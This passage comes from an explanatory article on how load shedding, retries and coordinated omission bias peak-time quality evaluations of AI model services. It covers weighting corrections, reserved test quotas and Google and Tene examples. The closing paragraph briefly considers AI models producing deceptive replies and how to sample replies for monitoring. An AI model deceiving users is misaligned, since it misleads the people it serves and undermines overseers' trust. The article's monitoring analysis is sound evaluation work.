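When the service sheds 90% of its peak tests, a rise of two percentage points in the peak fault rate appears as a rise of only about 0.3 points. Shedding can even make a change for the worse look like an improvement. If a new model needs more computing and the service has to shed 90% of peak tests instead of 50%, the measured fault rate falls from 1.6% to 0.8% even though no reply has improved.

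Retrying can produce the same bias without leaving a gap in the data. When its cheaper tier refuses a request, OpenAI suggests either retrying at increasing intervals or resending the request on the standard tier. Waiting saves money, but the test may then run in the quiet hour after the busy one. A team testing the busy hour should resend at once on the standard tier.

### Repairing the estimate

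If the team knows each test's chance of being shed, it can correct the figure by weighting. A peak test had one chance in ten of running, so each one that ran counts ten times. In general, the estimate is

Σ(yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 if test i found a fault and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the chance that the test ran. In the example this gives 2.3% on average.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. If the team plans 100,000 tests, 40,000 of them at the peak, and shedding leaves only 4,000 peak tests, the standard error of the weighted estimate is about 0.14 percentage points, compared with 0.05 if every test had run. The 95% confidence interval would be roughly 2.0% to 2.6%, which is still far more useful than the more precise but uncorrected estimate of 0.8%.

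Weighting also fails if a test's chance of being shed varies in a way that the team hasn't recorded. Suppose half of the peak tests use long prompts, and 9% of those find a fault, while the other half use short prompts, and 1% of those do. The average is still 5%. If the service sheds 98% of the long tests and 82% of the short ones, it still sheds 90% overall, but only 1.8% of the tests that run find a fault. Giving each of those tests a weight of ten produces a total of about 1.0%. The team needs separate weights, 50 for long prompts and about 5.6 for short ones. No weight can correct the estimate if the service sheds every test during its worst ten minutes.

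A small reserved quota avoids most of these difficulties because a known number of tests always run at the peak. Google's system lets a team set a separate quota for each criticality level, so an evaluation could have a small allowance at CRITICAL and run the rest of its tests at SHEDDABLE_PLUS. The reserved tests should be a random selection, including long prompts.

The peak should get a larger share of the tests than its share of traffic. For a fixed number of tests, the estimate is most precise when each period's share of the tests is proportional to wⱼ√(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)), where wⱼ is the period's share of traffic and pⱼ is its fault rate. Here, that puts about two thirds of the tests at the peak, whereas ranking evaluation last puts 6% there.

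Evaluations that grade replies users have already received need neither repair. The team can save a random sample during the peak and run the grader at night. The delay doesn't bias the result as long as the service saves the sample before any shedding begins. Only tests that have to pass through the busy service need the quota.

### Testers that wait for the service

Performance engineers have long known about a similar error. Many load-testing programs send a request, wait for the reply and then send the next. If the service freezes, the program stops sending, so it records one slow reply where a stream of independent users would have had hundreds. The engineer Gil Tene popularised the name "coordinated omission" for this. In the overloaded queue described earlier, a program that waited for each reply would send fewer than 20 requests in the ten minutes in which users sent 4,800.

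Tene (2013), in *Coordinated Omission*, analyses a test of logging software in which each part of the tester sent about one request per millisecond. Ten requests took 536 milliseconds each. If the tester had kept to its schedule, it would have sent about 535 more requests during each of these freezes, so about 5,350 results were missing, just over 0.1% of the five million recorded. Half of the missing requests would have waited more than 268 milliseconds. Including the missing requests, at least one request in 2,000 would have been that slow, compared with a few in a million in the recorded data.

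Tene points out that random data loss is harmless. The tester could have discarded three million of its five million results at random without materially changing the findings, but losing results because the service was slow distorts them. Load shedding biases an evaluation for the same reason, except that the service refuses the tests instead of the tester holding them back.

One fix is to fill in the missing results from the schedule the tester should have kept, which software can do automatically. Martin Thompson, another engineer, replied to Tene that this still makes the service look better than it is, because the missing requests would have added to the load and might have made the system collapse. Weighting has the same flaw, since it corrects for the tests that did not run but cannot show how the service would have handled them. Testers can avoid the problem by sending requests on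 a fixed schedule, whether or not earlier replies have arrived.

Whether a tester should wait for each reply before sending another request depends on whose behavior the test imitates. Brooker (2023) warns that a benchmark that waits for replies can greatly understate the longest delays in a service whose users arrive independently, as they do in most chat services. A single coding agent waits for the model before taking its next step, so a tester that waits imitates it well. But Brooker (2025), in *Good Performance for Bad Days*, objects that such benchmarks are unrealistically easy because their load falls as soon as delays rise. In a service with many separate agents, load may not fall this way because new tasks keep arriving.

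Refused requests can also be missing from an operator's own records. Google's *Managing Load* reports that when the game Pokémon GO moved to a new load balancer in 2016, true demand turned out to be 200% higher than Google and the game's maker, Niantic, had observed. The game's servers could not accept every connection, and refused connections did not appear in the monitoring of incoming requests. The companies concluded that they should measure demand as close to the user's device as possible. Google's own overload protection makes this more important, because a program that has had many requests refused starts blocking its own requests before they reach the network, so the server never logs them.

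In Google's invented example of an online dress shop, a load balancer makes an overload worse because it doesn't account for refused requests. Refusals take hardly any processing, so when the busiest region starts refusing requests, its average work per request falls. The load balancer treats the lower average as a sign of efficiency and sends the region even more traffic, while two other regions are nearly idle. The fix is to count each refusal as a sign that the server is overloaded. An AI company could make the same mistake if it compares two models by computing time per request and includes the requests each one refused.

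### Whether users should always come first

There is a strong argument for putting users first, because a refused user suffers at once, while most evaluations lose nothing by waiting. Tests also add load when capacity is already short, especially if they retry automatically. Google calculates that if a program can try each request three times, a badly overloaded service may receive nearly three times its normal traffic, and that limiting retries to 10% of the program's requests keeps the increase to about 10%. OpenAI's software libraries retry a timed-out request twice by default, so an evaluation script can add to an overload without its author intending it.

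Some measurement is part of serving users safely, and Google has long accepted this for its own machines. *Google Borg* (yangwwei, 2017) lists the priority bands of Borg, the system that assigns Google's computing jobs to machines. Monitoring comes first, followed by live services, batch jobs and best-effort work, also known as "testing". If operators shut down monitoring to make room for users, they would no longer know whether those users were getting what they came for. Monitoring in Borg means watching computers rather than reading a model's replies, but checking the quality of a small sample of live replies at peak load serves much the same purpose. Borg's order does not support putting every evaluation first, since testing comes last.

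How small the test quota can be depends on the fault it needs to detect. For example, a service that gets 400,000 requests during its daily peak might reserve 0.1% of them for tests. If capacity is short throughout the peak and each test displaces one user's request, the quota causes 400 refusals a day. A fault that raises the share of faulty replies at peak from 0.5% to 5% adds 18,000 faulty replies a day. The 400 tests would find about 20 faulty replies instead of the usual 2, so the team would notice on the first day. If a refusal is as bad as a faulty reply, the quota prevents as much harm as it causes if it reveals one such fault a day earlier every 45 days. A refusal is often less harmful, because the user knows about it and can try again, while someone who gets a false answer may act on it.

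For rare misbehaviour, the calculation gives the opposite result. If deception occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, 400 tests a day will find about one case every 25 days. A quota large enough to detect a doubling of that rate within a day would turn away a large share of users at peak times. It is better to check saved replies for deception overnight, on chips that would otherwise be idle.
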